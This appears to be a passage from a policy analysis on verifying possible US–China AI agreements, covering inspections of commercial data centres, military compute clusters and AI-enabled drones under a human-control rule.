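However, confidence-building measures can include visits. The Vienna Document, a set of voluntary military commitments among European countries, the United States, Canada and several Central Asian states, requires each member to accept up to three inspections a year of military activity on its territory. Russia stopped sharing information under it in 2023, which shows how easily a government can stop taking part. The United States and China could still try something similar without first negotiating a treaty, such as one visit a year to a data centre chosen by the host. These visits would not verify compliance, but they would give both sides some practice.

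How much further they might go depends a great deal on what kind of site the inspectors want to see.

### A commercial data centre with government customers

Suppose an American company runs a data centre with 100,000 chips and rents 5,000 of them to the Pentagon. A Chinese inspector asks to confirm that nobody is using the site for an undeclared training run.

A commercial data center that also does military work is a bad case by Vaynman and Volpe's test, because military and civilian work share a building. But the host is likely to be fairly tolerant of inspection, since investors, local planners and satellite companies already know a good deal about the site. The company can also keep the military's chips in a separate hall. American cloud companies have experience with this kind of separation, and Amazon has run a separate cloud for the intelligence agencies since 2014.

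The two governments could then have inspectors check the 95,000 commercial chips in detail, but confirm only that the Pentagon's hall held 5,000 chips and had no fast connection leading out. This would let the Pentagon keep its work entirely private. At the speed of the chips on the imaginary base, 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, which is too slow to be much use when developers release new models every few months.

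Ten such halls working together could finish the same run in about 58 days, so an agreement would have to limit the total number of private chips in the country or keep the connections between the halls slow.

The company may object more strongly than the Pentagon. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to TAG24. In November the government was also restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Letting Chinese inspectors examine chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to rent would be awkward. American officials would also suspect that a commercial data hall in China was doing military work, because China encourages its civilian and military industries to share technology.

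Even so, both governments are more likely to open this kind of secret site than any other, because the secret part is small and easy to separate, and most of what inspectors need to see isn't secret.

### A government cluster on a base

The imaginary base is a much harder case. It has enough chips for a forbidden run of its own, so the agreement has to cover it. But the host may want to hide its location, the number of chips and the work done there, and the base probably contains other secrets.

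Whether a host military accepts inspection will depend on how it uses its chips. If it uses them only to answer analysts' questions, checking the cabling may be enough, and the military might accept that once it trusted the procedure. If it trains its own large models at the base, it would have to accept an automated check.

Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They assumed that armed forces would use AI for secret work and that treaties might have to cover it, so their forecast is meant to apply to a base like this one.

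The five years in that forecast begin only when governments start funding the work and letting their engineers collaborate on it, and neither country announced such a project in the 2026 talks. If they began in January 2027, the system might be ready in 2032. The forecast describes what governments could verify, and is a much weaker guide to whether a defence ministry would allow monitoring equipment onto its base.

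The new equipment would help with both thresholds, because it would detect more and reveal less. A defence ministry would still worry about the installation visits and hidden functions in the devices. Whether it agreed would depend mostly on how much it feared a secret program on the other side. In 2026 Bessent was calling America's technological lead its best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes its lead protects it will see little reason to let the other side measure that lead, unless it begins to think that it is falling behind or that the technology is becoming dangerous to everyone.

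An agreement between the United States and China would also leave Russia's bases uninspected. Russia has far less computing power than either country, so both could probably tolerate this gap in a treaty on large training runs, but they would be much less comfortable with it in a treaty on weapons.

### AI inside a weapon

A rule on human control might permit a drone that finds targets with an AI model and waits for an operator's approval before it attacks, but prohibit one that attacks by itself. The two drones could be the same machine with a different setting.

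An inspector who examined the drone in a depot could perhaps confirm that the setting was correct that day, but the host could change it by radio the next morning on thousands of drones at once. A missile's warheads and stages stay as they are until someone rebuilds it, so missile inspectors never had this problem. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms inspectors have always relied on physical measurements that experts can repeat, such as the neutron readings that could distinguish a permitted Soviet missile from a banned one. No comparable instrument shows what an AI system will do. Researchers can partly work out how a model reaches its answers, but not well enough to convince every expert.

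The host state would also reveal more than it would in a data centre inspection. An enemy who knew how a drone recognised tanks could learn to disguise them, so a single look at the model might make the weapon useless. A commander would therefore have good reason to refuse even a friendly inspector.

Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "Very limited" to "Limited" in the same five years. More money would help less here than with data centres, because much of the difficulty is political and the weapons move around.

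Limits on the number, range or payload of drones are easier to verify than some other rules because inspectors could check them without touching the software. A limit on large training runs would also catch some military models before anyone put them into a weapon, but most models that steer drones are small enough to train on a modest number of chips. After an incident, a government could hand over the records of a strike to show that a person had approved it. This would work only if the rival believed the records and both states had agreed beforehand on how the weapon should keep them.

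The November understanding between Trump and Xi is harder to verify than any of these because it concerns decisions. A general could follow it for years and abandon it in the first hour of a war, without any prior change to the weapon. It is also too vague to check. Centrum.cz asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In a fast battle with a thousand drones, those rules would be very different. The two governments could specify which they mean without revealing secrets, but as of late November 2026 they had not.
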